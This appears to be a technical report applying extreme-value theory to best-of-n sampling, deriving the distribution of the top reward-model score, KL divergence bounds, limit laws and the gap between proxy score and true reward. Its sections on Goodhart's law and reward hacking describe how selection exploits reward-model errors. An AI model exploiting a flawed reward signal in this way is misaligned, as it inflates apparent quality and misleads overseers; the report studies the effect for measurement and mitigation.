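# Extreme-value theory for the maximum of sampled reward-model scores

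## Background: choosing the highest-scoring of n answers

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model answers the same prompt n times, a second model scores each answer, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. That answer's score is therefore the largest of n random numbers. Extreme-value theory is the branch of probability that deals with the largest and smallest of many random draws. It developed in the 1920s, partly through Leonard Tippett's work on cotton thread, whose strength depends on its weakest fibres. Hydrologists now use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood.

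A reward model's score is only an estimate of an answer's quality, so picking the highest of n scores favours answers whose scores are too high. The strength of this bias, and how it changes as n grows, depends on the shape of the distributions involved.

### Reward models and their errors

The scores come from a reward model, which is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard way to train one. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, then gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + exp(−(S_A − S_B))), where S_A and S_B are the answers' scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about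 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Only the difference between two scores enters that formula, so the zero point is arbitrary: adding 10 to every score changes no prediction.

The trained scores are imperfect because the training data are finite. Yang and colleagues expect a reward model to be fairly accurate on answers that resemble its training data. They see more danger with unfamiliar answers, because a poor one can receive a high score. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) add in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that goals such as helpfulness and safety are hard to put into one number.

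Researchers therefore keep two quantities apart. The proxy score S is the number that the reward model gives an answer. The true reward R is the quality that the score is meant to measure. In practice R may be a human judgement or a label that marks an answer as correct or incorrect. It may also be the score of a stronger reward model: Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people because human labels are expensive. The error ε is whatever separates the two, so that

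S = R + ε.

This equation is a definition, so assumptions are needed only for later claims about how large ε can get and whether it varies with R. S and R must be on a common scale, which takes some care because the zero point of reward-model scores is arbitrary. Gao and colleagues rescale every reward model's scores and shift them so that the original model's answers average zero. When R is a correctness label, 0 or 1, and S is in the reward model's own units, the size of ε means little, but one can still measure how often the highest-scoring answer is correct.

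### The procedure

Best-of-n sampling has four steps, which Khalaf and colleagues write out as an algorithm:

1. Draw n answers to the prompt from the language model, each independently of the rest.
2. Compute the proxy scores S_1, …, S_n with the reward model.
3. Find the largest of them, M_n = max(S_1, …, S_n).
4. Return the answer that has this score, choosing at random if several tie.

Choosing the highest-scoring of n answers doesn't use the true rewards R_1, …, R_n, which are unknown at the time of the choice. It leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Its only setting is n, and it requires generating and scoring n answers instead of generating one.

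Suppose that n = 4, that the true rewards are 0.7, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1, and that the errors are −0.3, +1.1, −0.2 and −0.6. The scores are then 0.4, 1.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The second answer is chosen, with M_4 = 1.9, although its true reward of 0.8 is below the average of the four. The errors sum to zero, so the reward model is right on average over the four answers, but it overestimates the answer that the user sees by 1.1.

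The gap is the difference between the selected answer's score and its true reward, averaged over many repetitions. Because S − R = ε, the gap is the expected error of the selected answer. Khalaf and colleagues compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from the bidder who most overestimated the item, and that bidder overpays.

The problem is an example of Goodhart's law, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) quotes in Strathern's 1997 wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law covers a mild case and a severe one, which are easy to confuse. In the mild case, the winner's true reward still rises with n, but more slowly than its score, so the gap between them widens. In the severe case, the true reward falls while the score keeps rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*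 (2026) treats the severe case as an extreme form of Goodhart's law and calls it overoptimization, but the rest of this report uses the more common name, "reward hacking". Because the gap also widens in the mild case, a widening gap does not prove reward hacking.

### The distribution of the maximum

For a fixed prompt, let F be the distribution function of the proxy score, so that F(x) is the probability that a single answer scores x or less. We assume that the n draws are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same distribution and is unaffected by the others. Separate calls to the same model with the same prompt and settings fit this description. Independent draws may well produce similar or even identical answers.

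The distribution of M_n follows in two steps, which *Large deviations of the maximum of independent and identically distributed random variables* (2015) also uses as its starting point. The maximum is at most x only if every one of the n scores is at most x. And since the draws are independent, the probability that all of them are at most x is the product of n equal factors:

P(M_n ≤ x) = F(x)^n.

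The formula F(x)^n for the distribution function of the highest of n independent scores is exact for any F. If 90% of answers score below some level, the best of 10 stays below it with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%, and the best of 100 with probability 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. The formula applies to each prompt separately. Scores pooled over many prompts follow a mixture of distributions, and raising the pooled distribution function to the nth power does not generally give the correct distribution of the highest score for any individual prompt.

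A change of scale makes the result more transparent. Replace each score by its quantile U = F(S), the fraction of answers to the same prompt that score no higher. If F is continuous, U is uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the reward model. The quantile of the winner is the largest of n uniform numbers, so it is at most u with probability u^n, and differentiating gives its density:

n·u^(n−1).

For n = 1 the density is flat. As n grows it piles up against u = 1. The median quantile of the winner is 2^(−1/n), and the chance that the winner comes from the top 1% of answers is 1 − 0.99^n:

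| n | Median percentile of the winner | Chance that the winner is above the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 84.1 | 3.9% |
| 16 | 95.8 | 14.9% |
| 64 | 98.9 | 47.4% |
| 256 | 99.7 | 92.4% |
| 1,024 | 99.93 | over 99.9% |

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) state in *Whether or Where?* that at n = 64, half of the selection mass lies above the 99th percentile. This is correct to within rounding, since the halfway point is the 98.9th percentile. It matters for evaluating reward models because benchmarks typically report how often a model ranks a pair of answers correctly, averaged over ordinary answers. A defect confined to the top 1% barely changes that average, but at n = 64 it affects nearly half of the answers that users receive.

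The density also shows that best-of-n sampling depends only on the ranks of the scores. Applying any strictly increasing function, such as the exponential, to all the scores leaves the selected answer the same. M_n and the gap change, but the selected answer's true reward does not. Expected true reward therefore depends on how R varies with the quantile u, which the calibration curve Q(u) describes.

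Real scores can break the continuity assumption. A language model with a limit on the length of its output has only finitely many possible answers, so F is a step function. The formula F(x)^n still holds, but the density becomes an approximation, which is good when no single answer is likely to turn up more than once among the n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact replacement for a finite set of answers with distinct scores. The probability that best-of-n returns the answer with score s is F(s)^n minus the nth power of the probability that a single sampled answer scores strictly below s.

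### How far selection moves the model

Best-of-n sampling turns one distribution over answers into another. Papers call each distribution a policy and commonly measure the distance between the two by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For policies P and Q, this is the sum over all answers y of P(y)·log(P(y)/Q(y)), which is the average of log(P(y)/Q(y)) over answers drawn from P. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the policies are identical.

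The standard formula for the divergence of the best-of-n policy from the original model is

log n − (n−1)/n.

The KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the original distribution is log n − (n−1)/n. To derive this, let u be the quantile of the winning answer, which has density n·u^(n−1). Selection multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile u by this same factor, so at n = 64 the very best answers become 64 times as probable and a median answer is almost never chosen. The KL divergence is the average of the factor's logarithm, log n + (n−1)·log u, over winning answers. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives the formula. The divergence is 0.64 nats at n = 4, 3.17 at n = 64 and about 10 at n = 60,000. Once n is large, each doubling adds about 0.69 nats.

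Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula is in general only an upper bound, although several papers, including one by Gao and colleagues, use it as an equality. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the higher-scoring answer with probability 1 − 2^(−n). The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, which is the divergence when an answer with probability one half becomes certain, but the formula grows without limit as n increases.

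Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves equality when no two answers share a score, the set of possible answers is infinite, and F is continuous and strictly increasing. If the set is finite, each answer occupies an interval of quantiles. The factor n·u^(n−1) varies within the interval, but the ratio of the answer's probabilities under the two policies is a single number, the factor's average over the interval. This averaging makes the divergence smaller.

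The gap between the formula and the true divergence depends on the probability of the most likely answer. Beirami and colleagues show that if no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ, so it is close when n²δ is small. For n = 64 and δ of one in a million, the error is at most about 0.008 nats. Long free-form answers often meet this condition because any exact wording is very improbable. Yes-or-no questions cannot meet it, since one of the two answers has a probability of at least one half.

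The formula does not depend on the reward model, so one that gave each possible answer an arbitrary fixed score would move the policy just as far as a good one. The KL divergence measures how strongly the procedure selects, but it does not measure whether the selected answers are any better. Gao and colleagues also warn against using it to compare best-of-n sampling with other optimization methods, such as reinforcement learning, because a policy can move far in directions unrelated to reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

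### Tails

For large n, F(x)^n is close to zero unless F(x) is very close to 1. The distribution of the maximum therefore depends mainly on the upper tail, the probability 1 − F(x) that a score exceeds a high level x, and in particular on the region where that probability is around 1/n.

A distribution is light-tailed if its upper tail falls at least as fast as some exponential. The normal distribution is the usual example. A standard normal variable exceeds 3.09 once in a thousand draws and 4.75 once in a million, so taking a thousand times as many draws raises the typical maximum only slightly. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its upper tail falls more slowly than every exponential. Kwa and colleagues express this condition as exp(tx)·(1 − F(x)) going to infinity with x for every t > 0. A Pareto distribution with upper tail 1/x² for x ≥ 1 meets it, and exceeds about 32 once in a thousand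 draws and 1,000 once in a million.

Strictly speaking, no reward model has heavy-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues point out that a model with a finite context window can read only finitely many inputs, so its scores have a largest value. They call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. This reading seems sensible, since n is finite too.

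"Heavy-tailed" can describe the scores S or the errors ε, which are different claims. Exponentiating the scores can turn a light tail into a heavy one without changing which answer wins, so a heavy tail in S is not by itself evidence that selection is going wrong. Kwa and colleagues regard light-tailed scores as strong evidence, but not proof, that the errors are light-tailed. They consider it unusual, but possible, for heavy-tailed R and ε to add up to a light-tailed S.

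This setup raises three questions. The first is what distribution M_n follows as n grows. For i.i.d. draws, this depends only on the upper tail of S, and if the shifted and rescaled maximum has a non-degenerate limit, that limit belongs to one of three families, including the Gumbel. The second is how fast the gap grows with n and whether the winner's true reward can fall. This depends on the tail of ε and on whether ε is independent of R. The third is how both answers change when the n samples are not independent, so that the probability that all n scores are at most x is no longer F(x)^n.

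## When the maximum score approaches a Gumbel law

The exact distribution F(x)^n has an uninformative limit because, as n grows, the maximum eventually exceeds every level that a single answer has some chance of beating. A stable shape appears only if we shift and rescale the maximum as n grows, so extreme-value theory studies (M_n − b_n)/a_n, where b_n is a location that moves with the maximum and a_n > 0 is a scale. The central limit theorem shifts and rescales averages in the same way.

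### The three possible limits

Suppose that the scores are i.i.d. with distribution function F, and that some choice of a_n and b_n makes F(a_n·x + b_n)^n converge to a distribution function H(x). Suppose also that H is non-degenerate, which means that it does not put all its probability on one value. Under the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, H must then belong, up to a shift and a change of scale, to one of three families:

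- Gumbel: exp(−exp(−x)) for every x
- Fréchet: exp(−x^(−α)) for x > 0, and 0 otherwise
- Weibull: exp(−(−x)^α) for x ≤ 0, and 1 otherwise

The shape parameter α is positive. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett described the three families in 1928. Boris Gnedenko gave necessary and sufficient conditions for convergence to each in 1943, according to *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes* (2025).

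The list is short because the maximum of 2n scores is the larger of two independent maxima of n scores. If a limit H exists, the larger of two draws from H must also follow H, apart from a shift and a change of scale. The larger draw has distribution function H², and few functions keep their shape when squared. Squaring the Gumbel function gives exp(−2·exp(−x)), the same curve moved right by log 2 (natural logarithm). Squaring the Fréchet function stretches it by a factor of 2^(1/α), and squaring the Weibull function shrinks the distance to its upper end by the same factor. Doubling n therefore adds to a Gumbel maximum, multiplies a Fréchet maximum, and moves a Weibull maximum closer to its upper end.

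Unlike the central limit theorem, which covers every distribution with a finite variance, this theorem doesn't guarantee that a limit exists. If suitable constants exist, F belongs to the domain of attraction of H. The distributions of some kinds of reward-model score belong to no domain of attraction.

There is an equivalent condition that is easier to work with. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, state it as

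n·(1 − F(a_n·x + b_n)) → −log H(x).

The left side is the expected number of scores, out of n, that exceed a_n·x + b_n. For the Gumbel law, the right side is e^(−x). The limit (1 − c/n)^n → e^(−c) connects this condition to F^n.

Some samplers use the Gumbel distribution for a different purpose. They draw the next token by adding Gumbel noise to a language model's token scores and choosing the token with the highest result.

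### Exponential scores

The proof of the Gumbel limit takes one line when the scores are exponential, with 1 − F(x) = e^(−x) for x ≥ 0. Take b_n = log n and a_n = 1. Then

P(M_n − log n ≤ x) = (1 − e^(−x)/n)^n → exp(−e^(−x)).

The Gumbel law has mean 0.577 (Euler's constant), so the expected maximum of n exponential scores is about log n + 0.577. The exact value is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. At n = 10 the approximation gives 2.88 and the exact value is 2.93. At n = 100 the two agree to within 0.005. The standard deviation of the maximum approaches that of the Gumbel law, 1.28, so the maximum does not become more predictable as n grows.

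### A test for other distributions

Most distributions don't cancel so neatly. Richard von Mises found a condition that one can check from the density f. Define

a(x) = (1 − F(x))/f(x).

For exponential scores, a(x) is 1 everywhere. In general, a(x) is the local length scale of the tail, the distance above x over which the upper tail falls by a factor of about e. If the derivative a′(x) goes to zero as x approaches the highest possible score (which may be infinite), the maximum has a Gumbel limit. Suitable centering and scaling constants are b_n, the score that one answer in n exceeds, and a_n = a(b_n).

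The condition works because it makes every such tail approximately exponential over short ranges. The logarithm of the upper tail has slope −1/a(x). If a′ is near zero, a(x) hardly changes over a distance of a few times a(x), so the tail shrinks by a factor of about e^(−x) between b_n and b_n + x·a_n. Since the tail at b_n is 1/n, the expected number of scores above b_n + x·a_n is about e^(−x), as the Gumbel law requires.

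Halder and Pehlevan present the condition as equivalent to membership of the Gumbel domain, but in general it is only sufficient. Ripples in the tail whose relative height vanishes leave the limit alone, and if they are steep enough they still keep a′ from settling down. For smooth textbook distributions the difference rarely matters:

| Scores | a(x) | Limit of a′(x) | Limit law | Typical maximum, to leading order |
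|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, tail e^(−x) | 1 | 0 | Gumbel | log n |
| Standard normal | about 1/x | 0 | Gumbel | √(2 log n) |
| Log-normal | about x/log x | 0 | Gumbel | exp(√(2 log n)) |
| Pareto, tail x^(−α) | x/α | 1/α | Fréchet | n^(1/α) |
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 1 − x | −1 | Weibull, α = 1 | 1 − 1/n |

The Pareto row fails the Gumbel test because its maximum has a Fréchet limit. With b_n = 0 and a_n = n^(1/α), the rescaled maximum has distribution function (1 − x^(−α)/n)^n, which converges to the Fréchet function. The von Mises condition for a Fréchet limit is that x·f(x)/(1 − F(x)) tends to a positive α. For a score with a finite upper end x_F, the Weibull condition is that (x_F − x)·f(x)/(1 − F(x)) tends to a positive α.

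A log-normal variable, the exponential of a normal one, is heavy-tailed, but its maximum still has a Gumbel limit. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) pairs light tails with the Gumbel law and heavy tails with the Fréchet law. This pairing holds for the paper's examples, the normal and the Pareto, but not in general. A Gumbel limit implies that the typical maximum grows more slowly than any positive power of n, which is a weaker condition than having a light tail.

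The log-normal case is also hard to recognise in practice. At the 99.9th percentile of log-normal scores, a′ is still 0.21, the same as for a Pareto tail with α of about 4.7. At the one-in-a-million level, it is 0.16. Someone who fitted extreme-value laws to a few thousand log-normal maxima near these levels would probably conclude that the limit was Fréchet rather than Gumbel.

The maximum of bounded scores can also approach a Gumbel law. This happens if the probability of landing within ε of the ceiling shrinks like exp(−1/ε), because a(x) is then the square of the distance to the ceiling, and its derivative vanishes there. Beta distributions give a Weibull limit, as Yano and colleagues note, because this probability shrinks like a power of ε.

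### Normal scores

For scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the usual constants are

b_n = μ + σ·[√(2 log n) − (log log n + log 4π)/(2√(2 log n))]

a_n = σ/√(2 log n).

The location comes from solving n·(1 − Φ(b)) = 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and φ its density. Integration by parts gives 1 − Φ(b) ≈ φ(b)/b for large b. Taking logarithms of φ(b)/b = 1/n turns this into

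b² + 2 log b + log 2π = 2 log n.

To leading order, b² is 2 log n. Substituting this into the small term 2 log b gives b² ≈ 2 log n − log log n − log 4π, and expanding the square root gives the bracket above.

The limit's expected maximum is b_n + 0.577·a_n. Here it is for standard normal scores, next to the version with von Mises's constants (the exact one-in-n level and the exact a(x) at that level) and the true expected maximum:

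| n | b_n | a_n | Expected maximum, usual constants | Expected maximum, von Mises constants | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.36 | 0.47 | 1.63 | 1.61 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.37 | 0.33 | 2.56 | 2.54 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.12 | 0.27 | 3.27 | 3.26 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.74 | 0.23 | 3.87 | 3.86 | 3.85 |

The approximation overestimates the mean by 6% at n = 10 and by 2% at n = 100. Additional samples raise the expected winning score less as n grows. Going from 10 answers to 100 raises it by 0.97 standard deviations, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by 0.61. The scale a_n also shrinks, so the winning score very slowly becomes more predictable.

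Published constants vary. For the scale, Yano and colleagues divide σ by the whole bracket in the formula for b_n instead of by √(2 log n). The ratio of the two scales tends to 1, so both are valid in the limit, but at n = 100 their scale is 28% larger and gives an expected maximum of 2.61, compared with the true value of 2.51.

### Why convergence is slow

Agreement on the mean hides larger errors in the shape. Let b be the exact root of φ(b)/b = 1/n and take 1/b as the scale. At the level b + x/b, the exponent of the normal density is

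−(b + x/b)²/2 = −b²/2 − x − x²/(2b²).

The Gumbel law keeps the first two terms and drops the third, which shrinks as 1/b², where b² is roughly 2 log n. The factor 1/b in the tail approximation adds another correction of the same order. The total error is therefore of order 1/log n, so halving it requires squaring n.

At x = 2, the expected number of scores above this level is e^(−2), or 0.135, under the Gumbel limit. The true expected number is 0.086 for n = 1,000 and still 0.110 for n = 1,000,000. The normal tail keeps getting steeper while the Gumbel tail falls at a constant exponential rate, so the limit overstates the chance of an exceptionally high score. Fisher and Tippett noted the "extreme slowness" of the convergence in 1928, and Peter Hall quantified it in 1979. *On the norming constants for normal maxima* (2013) gives his result that, with b and 1/b as constants, the distribution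 function of the rescaled maximum differs from the Gumbel function by at most 3/log n, and that no other choice of constants improves the rate.

The closed-form constants do slightly worse, with an error no better than order (log log n)²/log n, as *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) reports, again citing Hall.

Hall's bound is too loose for practical use. It exceeds 1, and is therefore uninformative, for every n up to 20, and it drops below 0.1 only at about 10^13 samples. Real errors are much smaller. With the closed-form constants and n = 100, the largest difference between the two distribution functions is about 0.06, in the lower part of the distribution. Anyone who knows F can avoid the approximation error by computing F(x)^n directly. The Gumbel limit is useful because it gives simple formulas and, when F is unknown, needs only a location and a scale.

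The slow convergence sometimes changes a conclusion. Yano and colleagues study problems whose answers are either correct or incorrect, with normally distributed scores in each group. Let r be the standard deviation of correct answers' scores divided by that of incorrect answers' scores. If r > 1, the probability that best-of-n picks an incorrect answer falls roughly like a power of n. Their Gumbel approximation gives the wrong exponent, 2(r − 1) instead of the r² − 1 they calculate without it. For r = 2, these exponents are 2 and 3.

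The limit theorem describes fixed values of x, but for an incorrect answer to win here, the best incorrect score must exceed its typical value by a number of scale units that grows with log n. The normal and Gumbel tails diverge that far out. The Gumbel approximation's error shrinks like 1/log n, so it can't establish a probability that shrinks like 1/n².

### Rescaled scores

Many systems report scores between 0 and 1, often by applying the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−S)) to the raw score S. This doesn't change which answer is selected, but it may change the limit law.

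The limit depends on the probability that the squashed score lands within a small distance ε of 1. Because the sigmoid is about 1 − e^(−S) for large S, this is roughly the probability that S exceeds log(1/ε). For exponential scores, it is about ε, which is a power of ε and so gives a Weibull limit. For normal scores, it is about exp(−(log(1/ε))²/2), apart from slower factors. This shrinks faster than every power of ε, so the limit stays Gumbel even though the squashed scores are bounded. For Pareto scores, it is (log(1/ε))^(−α), which shrinks more slowly than every power of ε. No choice of a_n and b_n then gives a non-degenerate limit, because the maximum's distance from 1 varies over more and more orders of magnitude as n grows.

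Exponentiating the scores has a similar pattern of effects:

| Raw scores | Limit for the raw maximum | After exponentiating | After the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Gumbel | Fréchet | Weibull |
| Normal | Gumbel | Gumbel | Gumbel |
| Pareto | Fréchet | none | none |

The exponential row includes all three limit laws, even though the same answers win each time. The type of limit, like a heavy tail in S, is therefore not evidence about quality by itself. It matters for predicting the score, or the gap, in particular units.

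### A perfect judge: error that falls like 1/n²

Halder and Pehlevan analyze a case in which a ceiling on the score is informative about quality, because the score is the negative of the error. Their model represents a language model grading another model's answers. For a given question, each answer is a single number y drawn from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The correct answer is μ_T, and the judge scores y by −(y − μ_R)², where μ_R is the judge's estimate of the correct answer. Best-of-n therefore returns the sampled y closest to μ_R.

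Suppose first that the judge is perfect, with μ_R = μ_T. The highest possible score is 0. A score within ε of it requires y to lie within √ε of the target, which has probability of about 2f·√ε, where f is the density of y at the target. This is a power of ε with exponent 1/2, so the maximum has a Weibull limit with α = 1/2. The probability that all n answers miss by more than √ε is about exp(−2nf·√ε), and integrating over ε gives the expected squared error of the winner:

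1/(2n²f²) = (π·s²/n²)·exp((m − μ_T)²/s²).

The squared error is of order 1/n² because the nearest of n points scattered around the target is at a distance of order 1/n. If the model's answers centre on the target and s = 1, the squared error is about 0.03 at n = 10 and 0.0003 at n = 100. If they centre two standard deviations away, it is about 55 times as large once n is large enough for the formula to apply, but it falls at the same rate.

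The rate depends on how often the model produces answers close to the target. If the density of y at a small distance u from the target behaves like |u|^c, Halder and Pehlevan obtain an error of order n^(−2/(1+c)). The normal case has c = 0, so the error falls like 1/n². With c = 1, the density near the target is proportional to the distance from it, and the error falls only like 1/n.

If the judge is slightly wrong, the highest score still climbs to 0 at the rate 1/n² with a Weibull limit, so only the squared error of the answer distinguishes this judge from the correct one. That error converges to (μ_R − μ_T)², from above or below depending on the size and direction of the judge's mistake. When it converges from below, further sampling makes the answers worse while the scores keep improving.

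Halder and Pehlevan also plot error rates for language models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with a strong mathematics reward model as judge. The error falls roughly as a power of n, but the exponent is not 2, and they attribute the difference to c > 0. They offer these experiments only as qualitative support, which is appropriate because an answer is either correct or incorrect, so squared distance has no direct counterpart.

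### Pass/fail scores and ties

A program that runs unit tests on generated code may return only 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If each of n independent answers passes with probability p, the maximum score is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n and 0 otherwise. After any shifting and rescaling, the maximum still takes only two values, and the probability of one of them approaches 1 as n grows, so there is no non-degenerate limit.

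The exact answer is simple enough that nobody needs one. With random tie-breaking, the winner is a random passing answer whenever at least one answer passes. Its expected true reward is

(1 − (1 − p)^n)·R_pass + (1 − p)^n·R_fail,

where R_pass and R_fail are the average true rewards of passing and failing answers. With p = 5% and n = 64, at least one answer passes with probability 96%, and more sampling can add almost nothing. Since all passing answers tie, extra samples can't push selection towards ever stranger ones, as they can when the score is continuous.

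Whole-number grades, such as a judge's rating from 1 to 10, behave similarly once n is large enough to make the top grade likely. Even without an upper bound, the maximum of whole-number scores may have no limiting distribution. If each whole number is half as likely as the one before, the maximum stays spread over a few neighbouring integers, and its distribution keeps shifting back and forth relative to them as n grows. A limit exists only if the probability of scoring exactly x becomes negligible compared with the probability of scoring x or more as x increases.

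Rounding can create ties in scores that look continuous. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, the sigmoid of any raw score above about 6.2 rounds to exactly 1. Two answers with raw scores of 7 and 12 then tie, although the sigmoid would preserve their order without rounding.

A language model with a length limit has a finite set of possible answers, so a highest-scoring answer exists and has positive probability. For large enough n, best-of-n returns that answer almost every time. The Gumbel law can therefore only describe the maximum score when n is large enough to reach the tail but too small for the sample to nearly always include the highest-scoring answer.

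### Groups of scores within one prompt

The scores for a single prompt may form separate clusters, such as one of high scores and one of low scores for a mathematics problem. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) assumes a mixture of two normal distributions with weights w_1 and w_2, and derives the maximum from that mixture. The paper introduces QAlign, which replaces best-of-n selection with a random walk through possible answers.

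Far enough up, one component supplies nearly all the high scores. It is the one with the larger standard deviation, or the one with the larger mean if the standard deviations are equal. Call it d. The upper tail of the mixture is then approximately

1 − F(x) ≈ w_d·(1 − Φ((x − μ_d)/σ_d)).

Multiplying by n shows that the mixture behaves like n·w_d draws from component d alone. The normal constants carry over with μ_d and σ_d in place of μ and σ, and n_d = n·w_d in place of n. If the dominant group contains a tenth of the answers, a hundred samples count as ten. (Readers of the paper should know that its a_n is the location and its b_n the scale, the reverse of the usual letters.)

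Faria and Smith use the result to compare best-of-n with a tilted policy, which multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(S/β) and renormalises. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims at the same policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Tilting a normal distribution of scores leaves its standard deviation at σ_d and moves its mean up by σ_d²/β. Setting the new mean equal to the Gumbel location gives

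β = σ_d/[√(2 log n_d) − (log log n_d + log 4π)/(2√(2 log n_d))].

So raising n resembles weakening the penalty, and best-of-n does not approach a fixed policy as the computing budget grows. The match holds only for the most likely score. The tilted scores keep the spread σ_d, while the spread of the maximum shrinks with n, as Faria and Smith point out.

The derivation holds only "far enough up" the tail, and practical sample sizes may not reach that far. Suppose that 90% of answers have scores with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the other 10% have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. By the rule above, the second group dominates because its variance is larger. But at n = 100, the highest score is typically around 5.3 in the first group and 2.6 in the second, so the top-scoring answer nearly always comes from the first group. The typical maxima become equal only at about n = 50,000. For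 the sample sizes that people use, computing both tails at the relevant level is safer than relying on the larger variance.

Faria and Smith infer from histograms that reward-model scores are normally distributed. They suggest the central limit theorem as the cause, since a neural network adds up a very large number of terms. That argument gives little support for the Gumbel constants, because the theorem describes the middle of a distribution, and a sum can look normal there while its extreme tail does not. Only measurements in the tail can show whether the constants apply.

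### Scores pooled over prompts

Groups of answers to the same prompt belong in one distribution function F, because each of the n sampled answers may come from any group. The maximum is taken separately for each prompt, so raising a distribution function pooled across prompts to the nth power gives the wrong distribution for the maximum, and the error can be large.

Suppose that scores within each prompt are normal with standard deviation 1, and that the prompts' means are normal with standard deviation 2. The pooled scores then have a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24, so treating them as one population puts the expected maximum of 100 draws 5.6 points above the overall mean. The expected improvement from best-of-100 is only 2.5 points on every prompt. The pooled figure is too high because it includes the variation between prompts, which sampling more answers to the same prompt can't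 exploit. A histogram of the winning scores wouldn't look like a Gumbel law either, since most of its spread comes from the normally distributed prompt means.

Pooling scores across prompts can even change the type of limit. If every prompt has normal scores with the same mean but a different variance, and the reciprocal of the variance follows a gamma distribution across prompts, then the pooled scores follow Student's t-distribution. This distribution has a power-law tail, so the maximum of pooled draws has a Fréchet limit. The limit for each separate prompt is still Gumbel, and that is the relevant limit for best-of-n because it selects only among responses to the same prompt.

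## How the gap grows when errors are independent of quality

The norming constants in the previous section describe how the winning score increases with n. Part of that increase comes from better quality and part from error, in proportions that depend on the distributions of R and ε. This section assumes that ε is independent of R, so the reward model's errors have the same distribution for good and bad answers. Real reward models probably violate this assumption, and the next section drops it.

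### Normal rewards and normal errors

Suppose that R and ε are normal with mean 0 and standard deviations σ_R and σ_ε. The score S = R + ε is then normal with variance σ_S² = σ_R² + σ_ε². Let m_n be the expected maximum of n independent standard normal variables, which is about 2.51 for n = 100. The winner's expected score is σ_S·m_n.

The winner's true reward follows from a regression. Because R and S are jointly normal, the expected true reward at score s is a straight line with slope Cov(R, S)/Var(S). Independence makes the covariance equal to σ_R², so

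E[R | S = s] = (σ_R²/σ_S²)·s.

The scores of the other answers carry no further information about the winner's reward, since the draws are independent. Averaging the line over the winner's score gives:

- expected score: σ_S·m_n
- expected true reward: (σ_R²/σ_S)·m_n
- gap: (σ_ε²/σ_S)·m_n

Gao and colleagues give the same regression line. They show that it also holds approximately when R is normal and the errors, whatever their shape, stay within a narrow range.

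With σ_R = σ_ε = 1, half of every gain in score is real:

| n | Expected score | Expected true reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |

The gap between score and true reward grows without limit, roughly in proportion to √(2 log n), but so does the true reward. With a much noisier reward model, the true reward makes up a smaller share of the score but still grows. If σ_ε = 3 and σ_R = 1, the highest-scoring of 100 answers has an expected score of 7.93 and an expected true reward of only 0.79, but further sampling still raises the expected true reward.

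Gao and colleagues classify this loss as "regressional" Goodhart, a term from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy. They point out that if it were the only effect, true reward would always rise with the score. So if true reward falls in an experiment, either the errors have some other distribution or they depend on quality.

### True reward as a function of rank

For other distributions the regression is no longer a straight line, and it is easier to work with ranks. As before, let U = F(S) be an answer's quantile among answers to the same prompt. The calibration curve is

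Q(u) = E[R | U = u],

the average true reward of answers at quantile u. Let V(n) be the expected true reward of the answer that best-of-n selects. Then, if scores are continuous,

V(n) = ∫ Q(u)·n·u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The proof takes three steps:

1. The n answers are interchangeable, so V(n) is n times the contribution of the first one, which is the average of R_1 over the cases where it wins (counting zero when it loses).
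2. If the first answer has quantile u, it wins when all n − 1 others have lower quantiles. This has probability u^(n−1), whatever R_1 is, so V(n) = n·E[R_1·U_1^(n−1)].
3. Averaging R_1 over answers with the same quantile replaces it with Q(U_1). Since U_1 is uniform, the expectation is the integral above.

If Q(u) = u, for example, then V(n) = n/(n + 1).

Gui and colleagues treat the identity as standard and credit Khalaf and colleagues with the framework behind it. The identity needs no assumption about the errors, not even that they are independent of R. V(n) is linear in Q, so its average over prompts is the same integral applied to the average calibration curve. Pooled distribution functions don't have this property.

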